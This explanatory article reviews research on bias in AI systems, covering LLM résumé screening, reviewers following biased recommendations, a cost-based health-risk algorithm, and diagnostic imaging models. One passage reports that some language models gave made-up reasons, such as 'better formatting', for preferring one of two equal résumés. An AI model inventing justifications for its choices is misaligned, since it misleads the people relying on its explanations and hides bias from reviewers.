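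The models scored women moderately higher than men, and generally scored Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. GPT-3.5's disparities were about average for the models, and ran in the opposite direction to those Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo. The pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, told GPT-3.5 to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. The two audits used different jobs, materials and forms of answer, any of which might explain the disagreement.

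In the published version of the study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues also hypothesise that post-training is the likely cause. Wilson and Caliskan's results fit this loosely, since developers had fine-tuned the models they tested mainly to match documents rather than to give answers that people like. But their result reversed when the names changed, although the training stayed the same.

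Another weakness of the audit by Gao and colleagues is its use of one-word answers. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from résumés for 14 jobs. One model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, gave the weaker résumés lower average scores out of 100 for all 14 jobs, but shortlisted them less often for only two. A yes-or-no answer that can miss the loss of three qualifications could also miss a modest effect of a name. Gao and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offered it. Karvonen and Marks have found that more realistic prompts can reveal bias that doesn't appear with simple ones.

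### Group membership beyond the name

Swapping names can't detect bias in a model that ignores names but infers race or sex from the rest of the application. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the teachers' applications, the differences in selection rates between groups barely changed. Language models could often still infer an applicant's race and sex from what remained.

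Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to separate the routes by which race or sex reaches a score. They generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations from American population statistics, so that education, experience, names and home states vary with race, sex and age roughly as they do among real workers. They then split the total effect of race or sex on a score into three parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through name and address

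An employer may be able to defend the part of a gap between groups that comes through education and experience, because those can be relevant to the job, but it would struggle to defend the part that comes through a name or address.

The split can reveal a bias that comparing average scores would miss. Suppose a model adds two points to men's scores because it infers their sex, while the women in the pool have enough extra education to earn two points more. The average scores are then equal, even though the model favours men. Yu and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in 6 of 120 cases, each a combination of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute. In 53 of the 120, both the qualifications route and the name-and-address route affected scores.

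They also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases in which the résumé neither stated race or sex nor included a photograph. A model that reads only a résumé can learn someone's sex only from the résumé, so "direct" is an odd word for this effect. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models infer it from details such as names and education. Their method also merges variables with many values into broad categories, so some of the "direct" effect may come from differences between names that the categories group together. The 49 cases are good evidence that leaving race and sex off a résumé doesn't remove their influence, but weaker evidence of how that influence occurs. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

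The groups an audit compares also depend on the country. Roy and colleagues tested four models on Indian surnames, comparing those associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects, with other surnames. They found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting, but individual scores sometimes differed sharply. One model gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same weakened résumé, after giving both 85 for the full version. The researchers picked out such examples afterwards, and some favoured the opposite group, so the examples show unstable scoring more than caste bias. In a parallel test with names common in the United States, only Nemotron-3-Ultra scored the groups differently. For one surgeon's résumé, its median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

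None of these audits examined the commercial screening products at issue in lawsuits such as *Mobley v. Workday*. A vendor may add its own instructions, filters and data to a general model, so the product could be more or less biased than the model alone.

### Can the models tell who is better qualified?

Choosing applicants at random would treat groups equally but would not reliably select the best candidate. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether models choose the right applicant as well as whether they treat groups equally. They started with a résumé that met a job's requirements, then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones to create pairs in which one candidate was known to be better. They also created pairs with equal qualifications, where the right answer was to decline to choose.

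When the candidates differed by a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one 87% to 93% of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-5 did so 83% to 90% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 50% to 59%. When the candidates differed by three qualifications, all three models did better, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were right at least 98% of the time. Most errors were refusals to choose, which a human reviewer could still correct, but Llama 3.1 8B picked the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors. Accuracy fell by about nine points on average with real résumés from Reddit.

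The demographic differences appeared in the equal pairs. When a résumé mentioned race or sex openly, for example through an award from a professional association, the models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of pairs and candidates from the other groups in 24% on average. When forced to choose, the models picked White men least often, although GPT-5 was close to even. Some models' explanations included made-up reasons, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés had much the same format.

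Even a small preference that mainly affects choices between equally qualified applicants can decide who gets an interview, because a popular job can attract thousands of applicants, many of them close to the cut-off. Irrelevant details other than identity, such as the order of the résumés, can matter just as much. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. When it came first, two of the models chose it less than half the time.

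### Does human review correct the bias?

Employers often respond to these concerns by keeping a person in charge of hiring decisions. A news release from the University of Washington cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they reject no applicant without human review. Such review protects applicants only if reviewers notice and resist biased recommendations.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), tested how biased AI recommendations affect people's hiring choices, using 528 participants recruited online. For each job, participants saw two White men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified, plus one unqualified candidate. They had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Because three is odd, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose more men from one group than the other. Participants first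 chose without advice, then in later rounds saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had set these recommendations themselves, basing the moderate level of bias on the behaviour of real models.

The results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, were as follows.

| Recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring White candidates | Chance that a participant picked mostly White candidates |
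|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly and resisted severely biased ones only a little. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates when the recommendations were severely biased against those candidates.

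Most of the participants were not professional recruiters, and all the candidates were men. The candidates were also equally qualified, so following the advice never meant hiring someone worse. A recruiter might be more likely to disagree if the system recommended a plainly weaker applicant. But Castleman and colleagues found the models' preferences among equal candidates, where a reviewer has little reason to reject the model's recommendation. Cowgill's recruiters, who were working on real vacancies, also agreed with the model much more often once they knew its recommendation.

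Training reviewers may help, but the evidence is weak. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links racial groups with high or low status. They appeared about 13% more likely to choose candidates who defied the stereotype. None of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, though the university's news release describes the result as a 13% drop in bias.

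A reviewer can't tell from one shortlist whether a recommendation is biased or a reasonable choice between equals. The pattern appears only across many shortlists, so an employer has to record recommendations and outcomes by group and check the totals. The employer could also ask reviewers to choose before they see the model's advice, since participants without advice favoured neither group. However, the experiment did not test whether people would keep their first choice after seeing the advice.

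## Why did a health-care algorithm pass over equally sick Black patients?

The algorithm predicted patients' health-care costs, and American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) traced the bias to the choice to predict cost. Researchers who audit hiring models usually see only the models' outputs, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' later medical records. This let them work out how the bias arose as well as measure it.

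Health systems and insurers used the algorithm to choose patients for "high-risk care management", not to diagnose them. These programmes give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and closer coordination of their treatment. They are expensive, so places are scarce. Patients whose needs the algorithm underestimated kept their ordinary care but lost a chance at extra help meant to prevent emergencies.

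The study does not name the product. In a statement to a Senate hearing, Senator Ron Wyden (2024) identified its developer as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* identifies the product as Impact Pro. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

### Sicker at the same score

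Obermeyer and colleagues studied insured primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill.

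A count of diagnosed conditions may miss illnesses in people who see doctors less often, so the researchers also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients' blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher than white patients', and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier medical studies, these gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

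To see how this affected enrolment, the researchers simulated an algorithm without the gap. They replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients selected automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure describes the gap better than it describes what a fair tool would achieve. The swaps go in only one direction, so a very sick White patient below the cut-off never moves up. The swaps also rely on knowing who turned out to be ill, which a real algorithm would have to forecast. When the researchers trained their own model to forecast illness, it selected groups that were 27% to 29% Black, depending on how many patients they let in.

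### From cost to bias, step by step

The algorithm was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending from the previous year's insurance claims. The claims data included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race.

Cost is a tempting proxy label for health needs. In written testimony to the Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) points out that "there is no variable available called 'future health needs'". But costs are in many data sets and need no cleaning, as Obermeyer told Scientific American for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Caring for sicker people also costs more on average, so the proxy looks sensible.

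But spending depends on getting care as well as needing it. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that they often got care late.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain this. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and that some doctors treat Black patients differently or have not earned their trust. In an experiment they cite, Black patients who were randomly assigned to doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

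A simplified example shows what such a gap does to a score. Suppose a patient with n chronic conditions costs the following amount each year:

White patients: $3,000 + $1,800n

Black patients: $1,200 + $1,800n

A White patient with three conditions costs $8,400. A Black patient costs $6,600 with three conditions and $8,400 with four. A model that predicted cost perfectly would therefore give the same score to a White patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four. More generally, if Black patients cost d dollars less at the same level of illness and each condition adds b dollars, Black patients have d/b more conditions than White patients with the same score. Predicting cost more accurately would not shrink this gap, because d and b describe how the health system spends money, not errors in the model.

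The same arithmetic explains why the algorithm passed one test of calibration and failed another. Let R be the score, C the cost in the following year and H the number of chronic conditions:

cost: E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White]

health: E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the algorithm's predictions only with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

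Comparing average scores would have been even more misleading. Black patients in the sample had 58% more active chronic conditions than White patients but cost only 12% more overall ($8,442 against $7,540). Their average score was slightly higher, so an auditor might have concluded that the algorithm slightly favoured them.

The algorithm was not given patients' race, but it most likely reproduced the racial gap in spending through data on their past use of care. If its only input had been the number of conditions each patient had, it would have given equally ill patients the same score, and Black patients would have cost less than it predicted. Detailed claims data made its predictions more accurate, because someone who saw few specialists last year will probably see few this year, whether they are well or can't get an appointment.

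Extra information can therefore improve the prediction of cost while making the ranking by illness worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) re-examines this algorithm to study how the choice of inputs matters when the label is biased. A list of the inputs would not have revealed the problem, since past costs and diagnoses are reasonable inputs to use.

More records of Black patients would not have helped either, just as adding women did not help Suresh and Guttag's hypothetical hiring model. The algorithm would only have estimated Black patients' lower costs more precisely.

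### What happens when the label changes

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the label directly by training three new models on the hospital's data. All three used the same method and left out race. One predicted total cost, another the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up that year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest.

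The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk. The middle columns give these patients' share of all costs or conditions in the test data.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
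| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The group's share of total costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%, so the new label is worse for a hospital that wants to find expensive patients.

Even a hospital that cared only about savings would have had little reason to prefer a model trained on total cost to one trained on chronic conditions. Care management saves money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it tends to increase spending on primary care, so the costs that matter most are the avoidable ones. The patients found by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for 18.2% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost.

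The programme is meant to improve patients' health, but none of these labels measures how much better a patient would do with the extra care than without it. Health systems assume that the neediest patients benefit most. If some patients are too ill for extra appointments to make a difference, a model that predicts illness perfectly could still select the wrong people. Estimating the benefit requires comparing similar patients inside and outside the programme, which is much harder than predicting who will be ill.

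The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for how sick a patient is, because it counts only diagnosed illness. It is a closer proxy than cost, but a developer would still need to check it against another measure, such as blood tests.

A developer may be able to catch a bad label earlier with a method called AEquity. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a 2025 study, tested it on the same three labels and reported that 1,024 patient records, balanced by race and amounting to 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased label. However, the method compares labels that are already in the data, so somebody must first have thought to record a better one.

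### Doctors corrected very little

UnitedHealth responded to the study by saying it appreciated the "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The model did predict cost accurately, but that was never in dispute. The company also said that the score was only one of many pieces of information, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, also asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how one medical centre had used it.

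The hospital's enrolment records allow a partial test of that defence. Patients enrolled in the programme accounted for about 1.3% of the observations in the sample. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this group with the groups that other selection methods would have chosen.

| How the hospital might fill the same number of places | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
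| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted illness overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

In the second and third rows, the number of patients enrolled at each score level stays the same, and only the choice of patients changes. Doctors' choices raised the Black share by less than one percentage point over random selection, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each level would have raised it by nearly nine points. The last column suggests that the problem went beyond race, because the enrolled patients had no larger a share of the sample's chronic conditions than patients picked at random from the same score levels.

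Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole result to the doctors. Still, the result fits the hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in which people mostly followed biased recommendations.

### The repair, and whether anyone uses it

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The replication resolves much of Burghard's worry about relying on a single medical centre, at least for the score itself.

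The researchers and the company then replaced the label, future cost, with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. They kept the same sample, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The new version still left out race and needed no special fairness technique, which is why Obermeyer and colleagues call label bias fixable.

It is much less clear whether patients ever benefited. Obermeyer had worked unpaid with the company's technical teams to rebuild the algorithm, but did not know whether the company was now selling the new version or the original, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, the record of a Senate Finance Committee hearing in February 2024. Obermeyer added that none of the companies behind cost-based tools of this kind had publicly disavowed the approach. In written testimony, Obermeyer stated more firmly that many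 of the biased algorithms "remain in use today".

Wyden suggested at the hearing that about 100 million patients still faced this discrimination. The number was a rough guess based on an estimate that such tools were affecting 150 million patients a year in 2019. Obermeyer replied that cost-predicting algorithms were still in use, but did not confirm the number.

Optum was still advertising Impact Pro around the time of the 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare, which is mentioned in a notice on the product page, *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*. The page says the tool can "identify individuals who will benefit most from population health management programs" and describes it as "predicting future risk", which could mean a risk of illness or expense. In his testimony, Obermeyer objects to this ambiguity and argues that developers who predict costs should not be able to market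 the result as a measure of health risks or needs.

Obermeyer infers that the old tools are still in use mostly from the lack of evidence that companies withdrew them. But a hospital can find out whether its own tool is one of them by asking the vendor what label it predicts. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth, recommends first writing down what information an ideal algorithm would give the person making the decision. The hospital can then compare that with what its algorithm predicts.

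### A knee scale that misses the cause of pain

A bad label can also distort diagnosis. Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain than other patients, even when radiologists grade the disease on their X-rays as equally severe. One explanation is that something outside the knee, such as stress, makes the pain worse. Another is that the grading scale misses damage inside the knee. Treatment depends on which explanation is right, because surgery and physical therapy can help with a damaged joint but not with stress in a patient's life.

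The standard scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, runs from 0 to 4. Its developers studied White British populations decades ago. A model trained to copy radiologists' grades would also miss whatever the scale misses.

Emma Pierson and colleagues therefore used a different label in a 2021 *Nature Medicine* paper. They trained a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient had reported in that knee. The data came from 4,172 people in the United States who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained and tuned the network on 2,877 of them and tested it on the other 1,295.

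The pain score runs from 0 to 100, with lower numbers meaning worse pain, and Black patients scored 10.6 points lower on average. Among patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only about 9% of it. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43%, nearly five times as much. The network's score also accounted for more of the gaps by income and education than the grade did.

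| Gap in pain | Size in points | Explained by radiologists' grade | Explained by the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

This result would be misleading if the network could detect race from an X-ray and so predict more pain for Black patients without finding anything wrong with their knees. Pierson and colleagues checked for this. The network's score still predicted pain after they accounted for race, income and education, only modestly less strongly, and it predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did both among Black patients and among the others. The score therefore reflected something about the knee, although these checks can't rule out that race also contributed.

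Unlike the cost algorithm, this model also depended on who was in the training sample. The researchers retrained it without any Black patients and compared it with models trained on equally large samples that included them. The model trained without Black patients reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did, while the others reduced it 4.9 times as much on average. Predicting pain instead of the grade helped even without Black patients in the training data, but including them roughly doubled the reduction.

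This could greatly affect treatment, because surgeons are more likely to offer a knee replacement to someone whose X-ray looks severe. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that required both severe pain and a severe X-ray. Under this rule, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified with the usual grade and 22% with the network's score, though they set the threshold so that the same number of knees counted as severe overall.

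The researchers acknowledge that this part of the study is speculative. They did not observe surgeons' decisions or test whether the newly eligible patients would do better with an operation. They also could not identify which features of the knee the network was using. The network's score accounted for 16% of the variation in pain between individuals and the radiologists' grade for 10%, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

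## Which patients do diagnostic models miss?

In laboratory evaluations, diagnostic models have missed disease more often in women, in people with dark skin, and in Black, Hispanic, young and low-income patients. The cost-predicting algorithm had plenty of data on Black patients; the problem was its label. Models that read medical images can also have bad labels, but some were trained on too few people from certain groups. Part of the measured gap may also come from the cutoff researchers use to separate ill patients from healthy ones.

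### Training on one sex

The cleanest evidence about missing groups comes from an experiment that varied only the share of women in the training data. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) used ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a neural network on sets in which women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images, then tested it on men and women separately. They ran the experiment 20 times with different random splits of the data.

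They also gave the male and female sets equal numbers of cases of each of the 14 diseases. Otherwise a model might do badly on women because its training data included few ill women, rather than few women overall.

They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Unlike an error rate, the AUC does not depend on a cut-off between ill and healthy.

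Models trained only on men did consistently worse on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. Even when one sex supplied a quarter of the images, average performance on that sex across the diseases was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Larrazabal and colleagues found the same tendency with two other network designs and with CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford.

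The balanced models did about as well on each sex as models trained on that sex alone. A balanced set has only half as many images of women as an all-female set of the same size, so the men's images made up for the missing women's. A hospital can therefore balance its data with little or no loss of performance for either sex. The losses from imbalance were statistically significant, but the article's text doesn't give their average size, so we can't use it to estimate how many more ill women a model trained mostly on men would miss.

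### Skin cancer on dark skin

The gap is much larger in skin disease, where the data were more lopsided. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) report in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* that no earlier public test set for skin-disease models contained biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin. They built one from the records of Stanford's clinics and called it Diverse Dermatology Images. Its 656 photographs show growths that doctors biopsied between 2010 and 2020, so each label comes from a laboratory examination of the tissue.

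The set includes 208 images of light skin (49 showing cancers) and 207 of dark skin (48 showing cancers). Light skin is type I or II on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step clinical classification, and dark skin is type V or VI. The researchers matched the two groups as closely as they could by diagnosis, age, sex and date of photograph. They then tested three existing models. ModelDerm was trained on images of White and Asian patients, and DeepDerm and HAM 10000 on images of mostly White patients.

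Daneshjou and colleagues also fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000, continuing the models' training on the new images. They could not fine-tune ModelDerm because they had access only to its outputs. The table gives the AUC at each stage.

| Model | Original test | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, after fine-tuning | Dark skin, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
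| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

On dark skin, DeepDerm could not tell cancers from harmless growths at all. At the cut-off chosen on its original data, it caught 69% of the cancers on light skin (about 34 of 49) and 23% of those on dark skin (about 11 of 48). ModelDerm caught 41% on light skin and 12% on dark skin. HAM 10000 classified most growths on every skin tone as harmless, because its original cut-off did not suit the new images.

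Skin tone explains only part of the models' poor results. The three models' AUC fell by 0.20 to 0.30 between the original tests and the light-skin images, and by a further 0.09 to 0.15 on dark skin. Doctors rarely biopsy a growth that is plainly harmless, so the Stanford set is full of ambiguous cases, and it includes uncommon diseases that were rare in the models' training data. When the researchers kept only the common diseases, ModelDerm's gap between light and dark skin disappeared, but the other two models' gaps remained.

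Fine-tuning closed the gap in both models that the researchers could retrain. Training methods designed to even out performance between groups had failed to narrow it in DeepDerm when they used only the old data. We would expect both results if the main problem was a shortage of images, as in Suresh and Guttag's hypothetical heart-attack model. However, the researchers tested the retrained models on images from the same Stanford clinics, so the results don't show whether the improvement would hold at a new hospital.

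Diagnostic models need accurate labels as well as more photographs of dark skin. Many developers ask dermatologists to label images by eye, without a biopsy. Daneshjou and colleagues had three dermatologists label their image set this way and took the majority view. The dermatologists recognised 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. Among common diseases, the figures were 93% and 62%. A developer who relied on such labels would teach the model that about four in ten cancers on dark skin are harmless. Dermatologists get less information from a photograph than from seeing a patient in the clinic, so these figures don't measure how well they diagnose in practice.

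Later work also finds gaps, but smaller ones. A meta-analysis from December 2025, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled earlier results and found an AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025) reports a difference of 0.10 in diagnostic accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin for SkinGPT-4, a model that discusses skin images in text. The measurement of skin tone is also in doubt. A 2026 review, *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, notes that the Fitzpatrick scale was not designed as a general measure of skin tone, and that comparisons have raised doubts about how repeatable its ratings are.

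### Ill patients called healthy

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known result on chest X-rays. The team trained networks on three large public collections and on a combination of the three, which held 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. Women supplied 41% to 48% of the images in each collection, far more than the quarter at which Larrazabal and colleagues found a loss in performance, so a shortage of images can't easily explain the result.

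The study concentrates on one label, "no finding", which means the radiologist's report mentions none of the listed diseases. Calling an ill patient healthy is especially dangerous if a hospital uses the model to decide who sees a doctor first, because that patient goes to the back of the queue. A patient labelled with the wrong disease still gets attention, and the doctor may correct the mistake.

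Here the "positive" outcome is health, so the false positive rate counts missed illness. In symbols, the underdiagnosis rate of a group s is

P(model predicts "no finding" | group s, a disease is present).

In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, this rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The Stanford collection has the same pattern for sex and age. Only MIMIC-CXR had usable data on race and insurance, and only for patients admitted to intensive care.

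The exception was ChestX-ray14, where the model missed more illness in men and in patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that there were very few test images of the oldest patients and that the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses its researchers are studying.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the groups whose illness the models missed most often were also the groups whose healthy patients the models least often called ill. Models that were simply less accurate for these groups would have made more of both mistakes, so the researchers concluded that the models were selectively underdiagnosing patients whom medicine already serves badly. They also warned of "bias amplification", in which a model learns from doctors' missed diagnoses and then misses further patients whom the doctors had diagnosed correctly.

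### Could the test itself produce the pattern?

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the experiment could not support this conclusion. They argued that several faults could produce the same numbers, and that each would need a different repair. They did not argue that the models were fair.

One of these faults comes from using a single cut-off for groups that differ in how often they are healthy. In the Stanford data, 9% of Black women over 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 21% of those under 40. The figures for White women were 7% and 15%.

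Suppose 100 of 1,000 older patients and 200 of 1,000 younger patients are healthy. In both groups, 80% of the healthy patients and 10% of the ill ones have clean-looking X-rays. The rest have X-rays that look abnormal, and the model calls all of those patients ill.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-looking X-rays from healthy patients | 80 | 160 |
| Clean-looking X-rays from ill patients | 90 | 80 |
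| Chance that a patient with a clean-looking X-ray is healthy | 47% | 67% |
| Model's answer with a cut-off of 50% | Ill | Healthy |
| Ill patients called healthy | 0 of 900 (0%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Healthy patients called ill | 100 of 100 (100%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The younger group has more missed illness and fewer false alarms, the combination that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took as a sign of selective underdiagnosis. But every label in the example is correct and the scores are calibrated, so this combination alone can't show that a model has learned doctors' prejudice.

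The other fault is in the test labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random into training and test images, so if doctors had overlooked illness in some group, the labels would be wrong in both sets. Suppose 100 Black women in the test data are ill, but the reports describe 20 of them as healthy. A model that repeats the doctors' errors would appear to make no mistakes, while one that correctly identifies all 100 as ill would appear to raise 20 false alarms.

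The two objections imply opposite errors, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than the measured one. Different base rates can create the appearance of underdiagnosis even when doctors have mislabelled no one, while mislabelled test images tend to hide real underdiagnosis. Software also introduced ordinary errors when it extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. When researchers compared the Stanford "no finding" labels with radiologists' own annotations, the labels had an F1 score of only 0.76, where 1 means complete agreement. Another critique in the same journal, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), made the general argument about confounding.

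Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues anticipated part of the argument about base rates. They hold that equal rates of missed illness are desirable even when a disease is rarer in one group, because a missed diagnosis still harms an ill person in that group. But the model in the example treats young patients differently for a reason that a doctor might also use, since age does change the odds of illness. Whether the resulting gap is justified depends on whether the difference in base rates is real or comes from past failures to diagnose.

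Separate cut-offs for each group could equalise the rate of missed illness. Bernhardt and colleagues list this among the possible corrections when the labels are accurate. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that the hospital would need to know each patient's group, that small groups give too little data to set a cut-off, and that lowering one error rate can raise the other. If doctors have mislabelled the images, new cut-offs won't help, and somebody has to relabel them.

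### Race in an X-ray

The example with older and younger patients assumes that the model can tell the two groups apart. If it could not, it would give every clean-looking X-ray the same 59% chance of coming from a healthy person and miss 10% of the ill in both groups. The chest X-ray models all received only the image, without the patient's age, sex or race.

Neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists generally believed was not possible. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) report AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 for Black patients. A model trained at one hospital still scored 0.96 to 0.98 on images from another, so it was not relying on features specific to the first hospital. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck.

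The researchers then tried to find the cue. They tested how well some suspected cues predicted race without the image, and removed others from the images to check whether the network could still predict race.

| Suspected cue | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | Predict race from this alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these alone | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | Predict race from these alone | 0.57–0.61 |
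| Age, sex, disease and body build together | Predict race from these alone | 0.64–0.65 |
| Visible disease | Use only X-rays with no finding | 0.94 |
| Dense bone | Remove the brightest parts of the image | 0.94–0.96 |

The low figures in the first four rows mean that each cue reveals little about race, and the last two rows show that the networks could identify race accurately without the cue. They could also do so when the data came from only one hospital or one make of equipment. In most cases, one-ninth of the image was enough for nearly full accuracy. The networks could still identify race after filtering had removed so much that the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray.

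Researchers still don't know which cue the models use to predict race, and they haven't fully ruled out some of the explanations they tested. Clipping bright pixels may leave some bone in the image. Training on data with an equal distribution of diseases lowered the AUC to 0.75, so disease may supply some of the signal. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos but predicted race much less well. Their race predictions apparently relied on known medical differences between the groups.

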